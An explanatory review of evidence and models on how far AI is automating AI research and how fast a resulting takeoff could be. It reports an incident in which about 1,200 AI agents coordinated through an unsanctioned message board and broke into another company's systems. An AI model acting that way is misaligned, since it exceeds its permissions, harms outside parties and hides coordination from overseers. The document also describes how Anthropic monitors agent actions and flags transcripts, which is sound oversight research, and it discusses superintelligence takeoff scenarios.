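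Estimates of researcher uplift are another check on how much work still goes at the old speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled and infers an uplift of perhaps 10. Greenblatt's rule gives about 4.2. Cotra's figure is higher partly because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

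By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 10 would mean that at most 10% of researchers' former work still goes at the old speed. If σ is 0.5 and researchers can move their time freely, the limit is 32%. For an uplift of 4.2, the two limits are 24% and 49%. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, AI would need to have sped up a good deal of their other work too, unless σ is well above 0.5. But the uplift of 10 comes from a chain of rough assumptions, and Cotra says substantially higher or lower values are plausible.

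AI can greatly speed up research even when it doesn't work alone. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, Anthropic's speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

### Can AI choose the next step?

Many of the tasks that people still do require research judgment. Anthropic tested models' research judgment using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what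 the researcher had done.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64% of cases in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The researcher was known to have chosen poorly at these moments, so winning about half of them does not mean the models matched the researcher. To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If a fifth of a researcher's choices were poor, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 29% of the time overall. Hearing those better ideas would help a researcher a lot if they could recognize them, which also takes judgment.

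AI does much better when people define success in advance. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak model's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

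The agents came up with every experiment themselves, a kind of judgment people used to supply. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A lab could automate more research by scoring more of its problems this way. It would then depend on people to notice when a high score no longer reflected real progress.

### Work that is hard to check

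METR also found rapid progress in its newest tests, but mostly on work that is easy to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, that length had been doubling about every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

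The models did worse on tasks that need more judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason may be how companies train them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and training strengthens whatever worked, is easiest to apply when a computer can check the answer at once. It takes longer to find out whether a new research direction was a good one.

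A count of zero doesn't show whether the test designs were far from useful or nearly good enough. If they were nearly good enough, the next models could take over a task that humans appear to do entirely on their own today.

A high average score across many tasks can also hide a serious weakness. Jones points out that an average suits an exam, where good answers make up for bad ones, but is misleading for research in which a single mistake can ruin the result. A model that does most of a project very well but misses the key finding may leave the hardest part to a person.

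Still, even a flawed draft could save that person a lot of time if finding and fixing its faults takes less time than starting from nothing.

### Tasks that depend on other people

Some tasks are easy but difficult to complete inside an organization. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of working out employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts it requires may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some may conflict or be confidential.

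They call this organizational difficulty and distinguish it from technical difficulty, which is how hard a task is once the goal, the information and the authority to act are given. An engineering problem with a complete specification can be technically hard and organizationally simple. Deciding which team in an AI lab gets a week on the largest cluster could be the reverse, if the researchers who know each experiment's prospects also want the chips for their own work.

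Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that only 118 (23%) were presented as covering any of six kinds of organizational difficulty. When benchmarks included such difficulty, it was usually in a simple form, such as a written policy to follow or documents to reconcile. Hardly any involved working with colleagues. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which sells training data and evaluations to AI companies and could profit from demand for new benchmarks, but the gap they describe is easy to see in most existing tests.

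This doesn't prove that AI is bad at organizational work, because few people have measured it. Barres and colleagues mention that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 and then broke into another company's systems. Current AI agents can therefore coordinate with each other, though this may be easier when they share one aim than dealing with people who disagree.

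Organizations can also make this kind of work easier. Much of the difficulty comes from information that only certain people have and decisions that only certain people may make. A lab could record more of its discussions, let agents search them, and allow agents to start small experiments without asking. If agents did most of the work, less of the information would be in people's heads. Conflicts over large amounts of computing power would be harder to remove this way, because they come from scarcity.

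### How much attention AI-led work needs

The Amdahl's law calculation at the start of this discussion assumed that people spend no time on the tasks AI takes over. Suppose AI leads 90% of the work, but people still have to direct and check each task, which takes them a fifth as long as doing it by hand. They do the other 10% as before. Even if the AI works instantly, the overall speedup is 3.6 times instead of 10.

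If AI then took over half of the remaining human tasks on the same terms, the speedup would rise only to 4.2. Halving the time spent on supervision would raise it to 5.3. So once AI leads most of the work, making that work easier to supervise can help more than automating another task. But easier supervision would change the automation index only if it moved some work up a level.

Some evidence suggests that AI-led work still takes a lot of human attention. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive. They spent only slightly less time on each kind of task but produced considerably more. Because each piece of work took less time, they did more of it, and the extra work still needed their time. That survey came before the most capable agents, but more recently Anthropic's agents spent more time waiting for people than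 working.

New tools can also create new human tasks. Jones credits this point to the economist Bronwyn Hall, who notes that computers radically advanced some of the main tasks in particle physics while people's share of the important tasks stayed high. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic, where employees now spend more of their Claude sessions managing agents.

On the other hand, people don't have to examine every piece of work. IT之家 describes how Anthropic monitors its agents for dangerous behavior. An automated system checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Other systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. The number of agents could grow tenfold without adding much to the reviewers' work.

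The method works only as well as the automated ranking, and research mistakes may be harder to rank than dangerous actions. An agent's attempt to delete a database is easy to spot, but an experiment with a subtle flaw may look exactly like a good one. Checking its conclusion can take an expert longer than reading the transcript.

### Moving people to what is left

Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgment, its staff can spend most of their time setting direction and leave the rest of the work to Claude. It estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. In its view, AI research rarely advances through a sudden insight. Researchers mostly scale something up, find out what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at that.

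How much this would help depends on who can set direction well. Suppose setting direction used to take 5% of a lab's time, everything else becomes instantaneous, and σ is 0.5. If everyone can switch to setting direction and do it equally well, output can rise up to 400-fold. If only the people who already did it are any good at it, the limit is 20-fold. A lab would probably end up between the two, since some engineers have excellent research judgment but never had time to use it, while others would need years to learn.

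The incremental work may also require more judgment than Anthropic's description suggests. Trying and fixing things includes finding out what broke and noticing which of many results matter. If AI does these badly, the people who are supposed to set direction will have to keep returning to the details, and the remaining human share will be larger than a single-digit percentage.

Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organization can have. Its clearest success so far is automated code review. Reorganizing takes time, though, and each new model may move the bottleneck again before the last change is complete.

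A lab may also keep some human tasks on purpose. Anthropic measures oversight of its agents partly because of the risk that AI will begin making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). If a person must understand and approve each such decision, better AI can shorten the preparation but not remove the person. The lab could remove this bottleneck at any time by dropping the requirement, and a lab racing its competitors would have a strong reason to do so.

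## The feedback loop when some inputs stay fixed

If a laboratory handed all of its research to AI, progress would jump to a faster pace, but it might not keep accelerating. The change could be a one-time speedup, from one year's worth of progress per year to five. If progress accelerated, the five would later become ten and then twenty, because better AI does better research. The laboratory would have to sustain that acceleration while its supply of chips grew slowly or not at all.

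### A law of motion for software

Let A be the quality of a laboratory's software, which here covers algorithms, training data and everything else that improves AI without more chips. Research raises A, but it also uses up the easier ideas. Economists describe this with a law of motion, an equation for how fast something changes:

growth rate of A = a · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ / A^d

L is research labor, C is computing power for experiments, and a is a constant that sets the starting pace. The part in brackets is research effort. With the same computing power, 1% more labor raises research effort by α%. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The parameter d, which many papers write as β, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

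Forethought's central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and d = 0.25. Doubling the labor then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα), or about 1.23. If the laboratory doubles its labor only once, this gain fades, because it reaches the harder problems sooner. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. At that pace, with other inputs growing as before, the gain would shrink from 23% to about 10% within a year. The software would stay permanently ahead, though, and would end up 2^(λα/d) times as good as it would have been. The exponent is the returns parameter:

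r = λα/d

One extra doubling of labor therefore produces r extra doublings of software, or 1.2 with Forethought's values.

After full automation, the software supplies the labor. If software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, L is proportional to A, and the law of motion becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λα − d)

The growth rate rises with A only if λα is greater than d, which means r is above 1. Each doubling of software then doubles the labor, and that labor is enough for more than one further doubling. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

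Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, which one researcher writes in two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and the next doubling takes four and a half, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

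In the second case the doublings get shorter so quickly that software would become infinitely good after eight months. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall as software approaches some physical limit. Acceleration can also be gradual. With Forethought's central values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and software has to improve a millionfold before its growth rate doubles.

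### What a shortage of chips does to r

The law of motion above has a constant α because it uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which σ between labor and computing power is 1. If the two are complements, α, and therefore r, falls as AI labor grows, because extra researchers add less and less when they share the same chips.

Suppose σ is 0.7 and labor and chips start with equal weights. With L as a multiple of its starting level and the number of chips fixed,

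α = L^ρ / (L^ρ + 1), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ ≈ −0.43

α starts at 0.5. With λ = 1 and d = 1/3, r starts at 1.5, which looks more than high enough for explosive growth. The table shows what happens as software improves and AI labor grows with it.

| Software and AI labor (multiple of start) | α | r | Research effort | Growth rate of software | Growth rate if σ were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
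| 2 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.12 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 3.2 |

By the time labor has grown fivefold, r has dropped to 1 and software progress has stopped accelerating, peaking at only 14% above its starting pace. Research effort can never exceed about five times its starting level, however much labor the laboratory adds, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

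The outcome is different again if automation begins with a huge jump in labor. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labor. If labor and chips had equal weights just before that jump, research would go about 4.5 times as fast immediately afterward. But r would already be about 0.15, so the laboratory would get a large one-time speedup without any acceleration afterward.

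These results depend heavily on σ, for which there is no good estimate. At σ = 0.9, labor could grow about 500-fold before r fell from 1.5 to 1. The results also depend on whether better algorithms let the same chips run more useful experiments. If they do, each doubling of software doubles both inputs to research. In the example, r would then be λ/d, or 3, and the shortage of chips would never stop the acceleration. If experiments are useful only when they are as large as the biggest training runs, the results in the table still hold.

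People can also be the fixed input. The tasks that still need people limit a laboratory's research capacity, however many AI researchers it runs. The limit is about 370 times human capacity when AI can do 90% of the tasks and about 2,200 times when it can do 95%, using Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 between research tasks.

A similar limit applies if AI is good at improving only part of the training process. Suppose a laboratory trains its models in two stages, each using half of the chips. If AI improves the first stage until it needs almost no chips but can't improve the second, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, the basic structures of AI models.

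### When the supply of chips grows

Laboratories are unlikely to stop buying chips just as their AI becomes able to do research. In the example with σ = 0.7, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to the number of chips, so doubling the chips raises it from five times the starting level to ten. Once labor is plentiful, each doubling of chips eventually allows λ/d doublings of software, or three in the example. Software could then improve very quickly for years, but it would grow only at a steady rate if chips did.

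Growth in chips also matters if σ is 1 and r is slightly below 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and new chips lead directly to one extra doubling of software. That doubling supplies AI labor that produces another 0.8 of a doubling, which leads to another 0.64, and so on, for a total of five doublings. A feedback loop too weak to accelerate by itself can therefore multiply the software progress from each new batch of chips by five.

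The chips can also become part of the loop. A company with better models earns more or attracts more investment, and can spend the money on chips for research and training. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the software loop, so progress can accelerate even if neither is strong enough alone. They expect the economic loop to be slower, since data centers take years to build.

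### Forethought's estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the work by comparing the growth of a field's research labor with the improvement in its software. Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's study of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a type of mathematical optimization), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

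These studies mostly left out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Forethought included them and estimated r at roughly 1 to 4. But researchers had more chips every year while they made the historical gains, so Eth and Davidson lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed number of chips. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" unless people acted to prevent it.

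Forethought's later model, from August 2025, starts with the same figure for computer vision and adjusts it in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency only | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Models improve after their main training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains on ever-larger machines | 1.7 |
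| Some of the remaining easy gains will be gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is only slightly above 1, and several of the steps are close to guesses. The first adjustment doubles r because Forethought judges that a more capable model is worth more than extra copies of the old one. Small machine learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If the multiplier is 1.7 and the other steps are unchanged, the final value is almost exactly 1. Forethought accounts for the uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in which r is above 1 about 60% of the time.

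The adjustment for larger machines may also be too small. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the laboratory has enough computing power. Capabilities would then stop improving soon after the supply of chips stopped growing, even if automated researchers kept finding better algorithms. Real algorithms depend less on scale than that, but the evidence that recent progress has favored large training runs is a good reason to think historical estimates of r are too high for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips.

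### How fast and how large an explosion could be

Forethought ran many simulations to turn r into a forecast, varying the uncertain quantities. Each simulation begins when AI fully automates research, and the number of chips stays fixed. The initial speedup in software progress ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Forethought chose that median cautiously, based on several rough methods, including a survey of five researchers and a calculation from the law of motion that gave 15. As software improves, r falls steadily and reaches zero when software hits a limit equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

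In 57% of the simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years' worth did. Most of this could come from the initial speedup. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and fitting in ten years requires 20 times. Under the assumed range, the initial speedup alone has about a 60% chance of being at least sixfold and about a 17% chance of being at least 20-fold. Assuming that progress neither accelerates nor slows after the initial speedup could therefore give nearly the same results.

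Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. In 41% of the simulations, three years' worth of progress happened within four months, which requires software to improve 18 times as fast as before. There is only about a 21% chance that the initial speedup is that large.

Conversely, progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

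Forethought also tested the objection that each new model takes months to train. For progress to become twice as fast, training runs must take half as long, so the laboratory has to use some of its efficiency gains for shorter runs instead of better models. In a typical accelerating case, the pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. Accounting for training time changed the probabilities by only a percentage point or two. The calculation assumes that a laboratory can keep shortening its training runs, which may be difficult when parts of a run have to happen in sequence.

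Another version starts before full automation, with AI assistance increasing over five years as computing power grows. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, partly because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. Forethought has little confidence in any of the specific numbers and considers the distance to the limits of software especially uncertain.

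### Newer estimates and a test for today

More recent estimates of r are slightly higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that software progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it.

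That forecast's timing depends on more than r. The forecast averages the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and d = 1.01, assuming chips are not a constraint. A λ above 1 means doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating one another's work. With the same r but Forethought's value of 0.3 for λα, a tenfold acceleration would take about six years instead of one and a half. Software would have to improve about a trillionfold along the way, so it might reach its limits first. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump from full automation.

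Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true r could be higher or lower than estimated. The estimates measure labor by counting published authors, which may miss people in neighboring fields whose ideas contributed. They also use training efficiency, although the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how much compute a trained model needs to run. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, counting AI researchers may understate the value of gains in capability.

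Cunningham and colleagues tried to test whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration without full automation. They define this as AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labor, chips or other outside inputs. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that the loop is strong enough if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

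Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points. Even if the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll was correct and all of it came during that period, productivity would have risen by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The shortfall is larger if chips limit what faster researchers can achieve. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold productivity gain makes research only 2.1 times as fast, which is a gain of about 5% per point.

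The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7% a point. The loop would then meet it at 9% but not at 5%. An average over 16 points may also understate the value of the latest ones, since early coding tools helped much less than current agents. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

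### Trammell's argument about parallel research

Even with enough chips and no human tasks left, a laboratory might not be able to use all of its AI researchers at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the standard models leave out this limit. They represent the loss from working in parallel with a parameter, λ, that stays the same however many researchers there are. Doubling the researchers therefore always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a laboratory has a thousand or a trillion.

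Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once, could shorten this process, but somebody has to develop them first.

AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run much shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from the results and combine them. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology", which includes systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them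 together.

This adds another condition for an explosion. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, progress still explodes, but takes longer to do so. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

The law of motion gives a rough idea of how fast the technology would have to improve. Suppose progress is limited by the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, and a 1% improvement in software raises that number by φ%. Progress then accelerates only if φ·r is above 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software would have to raise the usable number of researchers by at least 78%. At r = 1.5, 59% would be enough. If r is only slightly above 1, even modest coordination problems could therefore keep progress from accelerating.

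Trammell gives several good replies to this. AI systems doing research can share code, experiment records and even memories without years of training, so automation could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. These systems could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding researchers who need coordinating. Copies of one model now tend to share the same blind spots, but developers may eventually be able to make a team of AI systems more varied in its thinking than a team of people.

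In Forethought's model, faster thinking already counts for more than extra copies. Making every researcher 30 times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of 5.5, while having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a factor of only 2.8. Faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment, but more efficient algorithms can, so software progress may relieve part of the constraint.

Chan and colleagues accept that the standard equations may fail with extremely large amounts of labor. Economists have checked these equations mainly against technologies that improved by a few percent a year. Trammell's argument shows that r above 1 isn't enough to guarantee an explosion, but it gives no estimate of how likely the constraint is to matter, because nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves.

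Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group can get before that happens. The experiment would need careful design, because a large group also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which can look like a failure to work together.

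## What published takeoff forecasts assume about bottlenecks

Nobody has measured how well very large numbers of AI researchers could work together, but anyone forecasting takeoff has to estimate the effect of this and every other bottleneck, or leave it out. The best-known attempt is the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published in April 2025. Their median estimate of the time from superhuman coding to superintelligence is about one year, assuming no growth in the supply of chips.

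### Four milestones and the gaps between them

The forecast starts with a superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. If the company's best researcher is worth N times as much as its median one, a superintelligent AI researcher is worth N² times as much as the best. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best people at every cognitive task.

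| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Forecast time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The progress multiplier is how many times faster software improves with AI than without it. It excludes gains from larger training runs, so it measures the speedup in R&D, not in AI progress as a whole.

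The multiplier rises across each gap. If it goes from m₁ to m₂ by the same percentage for each equal step of progress, a gap that would take people H years takes

H/m₁ × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the 19-year gap, this is 0.76 × 0.9/2.3, or about 0.3 years. The three gaps add up to 118 years of human research, completed in less than a year.

If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected the first two gaps to take about 0.55 years and one year, two to three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated.

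In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland calls the human-only times the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 19 years by assuming that AI would match a company's median researcher after 10 years' worth of research in total and its best researcher after 15. The jump from median to best therefore takes 50% more research. A superintelligent researcher is two more such jumps away, so total research must grow by 50% twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the first jump had taken 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

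### Surveys and guesses behind the multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times as fast but would do little to shorten experiments or the discussion of results. They estimated how much a company could gain by using its chips better. At present, giving the most important team all of the chips instead of a fifth might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could go about five times as fast. They put the overall gain from this flexibility at 1.5 to 3 times. They raised this estimate to account for smaller, less wasteful and more elaborate experiments, and lowered it slightly because copies of one AI system share blind spots. The result was a speedup of 5.8 times, which they lowered to 5.

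They tried three methods for the superhuman AI researcher, which gave 417, 26 and 24. The 417 came from extending the itemized method they had used for coders. They rejected it as too high, and acknowledged that this was also a reason to suspect that their estimate of 5 for coders was too high.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the 26 by starting with a company whose staff work 30 times as fast with the same chips, leaving a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had a median guess that a tenth of the computing power would slow them to 60% of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth, which reduces the 30-fold speedup to about 7-fold. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best,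 then took off about half for lack of diversity.

The estimate of 24 comes from a separate survey of five current or former employees of frontier companies, who typically guessed that 30 fast copies of everyone would make AI progress about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to isolate software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for quality. The estimates of 24 and 26 both include the same guess about quality, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

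Above 25, the multipliers depend mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The median guess among eight current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers was that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone's taste matched the best employee's instead of the median employee's. Two more jumps of that size would multiply the speed by about 10, raising the multiplier from 25 to 250. The 2,000 is a rougher extrapolation of the same kind. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the benefits of better taste show no sign of shrinking among the best people, so taste well beyond theirs would probably keep speeding up research. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment, because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

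### A bet against Amdahl's law

Steve Newman argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such large speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every part of AI research. That work includes cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities that each take at least 0.1% of the effort. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little or no help with the other 10. Those 10 take at least 1% of the effort, so research can go at most about 100 times as fast.

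In the most generous version of the example, if all 200 activities took the same effort, the 10 that AI doesn't speed up would make up 5% of the total and limit the overall speedup to 20 times. If AI also made the middle 40 only ten times as fast, the limit would be about 14 times.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a simpler version of the objection in their forecast. They argued that even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI didn't speed it up at all, AI could more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman accepts that better choices could help somewhat, but replies that they can't make up for every weakness. For example, a company can't choose good experiments for improving a model at a subjective task if it has no reliable way to tell whether the model has improved.

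A commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could support the opposite conclusion, because AI may be best at the work people do most slowly. This is partly right. The share of work that stays slow depends on how long people used to spend on it, and coding, where AI has helped most, took a large part of researchers' time. If the activities AI can't speed up took only 0.1% of the effort, the maximum speedup would be 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold. But there would still be a limit, and AI has improved fastest on work that is easy to check, whether or not people were slow at it.

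Ryan Greenblatt's stronger reply was that a superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, match the best people at any task that would otherwise be a bottleneck, and do it 30 times as fast. If AI is only as good as a person at the last 10 activities but works 30 times as fast, the limit in the example rises from 100 to 3,000. Newman agreed that the objection had depended largely on misunderstanding the milestones.

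Under this reply, the multipliers still hold, but the milestones are harder to reach. If a company's AI does 99% of research brilliantly but the last 1% badly, the company doesn't yet have a superhuman AI researcher. Fixing the last 1% counts toward the four human-only years before that milestone, and Newman's remaining doubts are mostly about whether four years is enough.

Applying the interpolation formula to Kokotajlo and Lifland's median times shows how much a limit would matter if one remained.

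| Highest multiplier that research can reach | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 1.7 years |
| 25 | 5 years |
| 10 | 12 years |
| 5 | 24 years |

Limiting the research speedup to 100 times would only double the length of takeoff. Bottlenecks would have to limit it to about 10 times to stretch takeoff past a decade, which under Amdahl's law means a tenth of the work stays at its old speed. If that much of the work can't be automated, Newman's argument seriously weakens the forecast.

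Greenblatt also thinks the multipliers are too high, for a different reason. A billion very fast copies of the best thousand mathematicians would surely speed up pure mathematics more than a thousandfold, because they wouldn't need experiments. AI researchers do need experiments, so the multiplier depends on how much more they can learn from the same chips. Greenblatt guesses that the best employee uses computing power about ten times as well as the median one, which would put a superintelligent researcher 100 times above the best. The survey's figure for the same ratio is 3.25, which would put that researcher only about 10 times above the best.

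Greenblatt also thinks the human-only times are somewhat too long, which partly offsets the high multipliers. On balance, Greenblatt expects a somewhat slower takeoff than AI 2027 forecasts, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

### What the multipliers require

Amdahl's law and Greenblatt's rule for labor and computing power can be used to calculate what each multiplier would require. The following calculation is not from Kokotajlo and Lifland, and it assumes a labor exponent of 0.55 and a fixed number of chips.

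| Multiplier | Most work that can stay at its old speed if chips are no constraint | Researcher uplift needed with fixed chips | Most work that can stay at its old speed with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 19 | 5% |
| 25 | 4% | 350 | 0.3% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 23,000 | 0.004% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The percentages assume that all the other work becomes instantaneous. If that work becomes only 30 times as fast, reaching a multiplier of 25 means less than 1% of all work can stay at its old speed, even with unlimited chips. The last column is so strict because the two bottlenecks compound. A shortage of chips raises the uplift researchers need, and a higher uplift means less work can stay at its old speed.

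Only the uplift of 19 falls within the range Greenblatt gives for the rule, so the others are extrapolations. The required uplifts also depend heavily on the exponent. A multiplier of 25 needs an uplift of about 100 if the exponent is 0.7, and about 46,000 if it is 0.3. If labor and computing power are complements, some of the multipliers are impossible. With the same weights, a multiplier of 25 requires σ above 0.80, and a multiplier of 250 requires σ above 0.87.

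An uplift of 350 is less extreme than it sounds, given the definition of a superhuman AI researcher. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 30, so the 30-fold increase in the number of researchers and their higher quality together have to contribute another factor of about 12. Kokotajlo and Lifland convert a 30-fold speedup of staff into a multiplier of 7, which implies a labor exponent of 0.57, almost the same as Greenblatt's. Their forecast accounts for the shortage of chips. Its demanding assumption is that AI can do all of the research at least as well as the best people.

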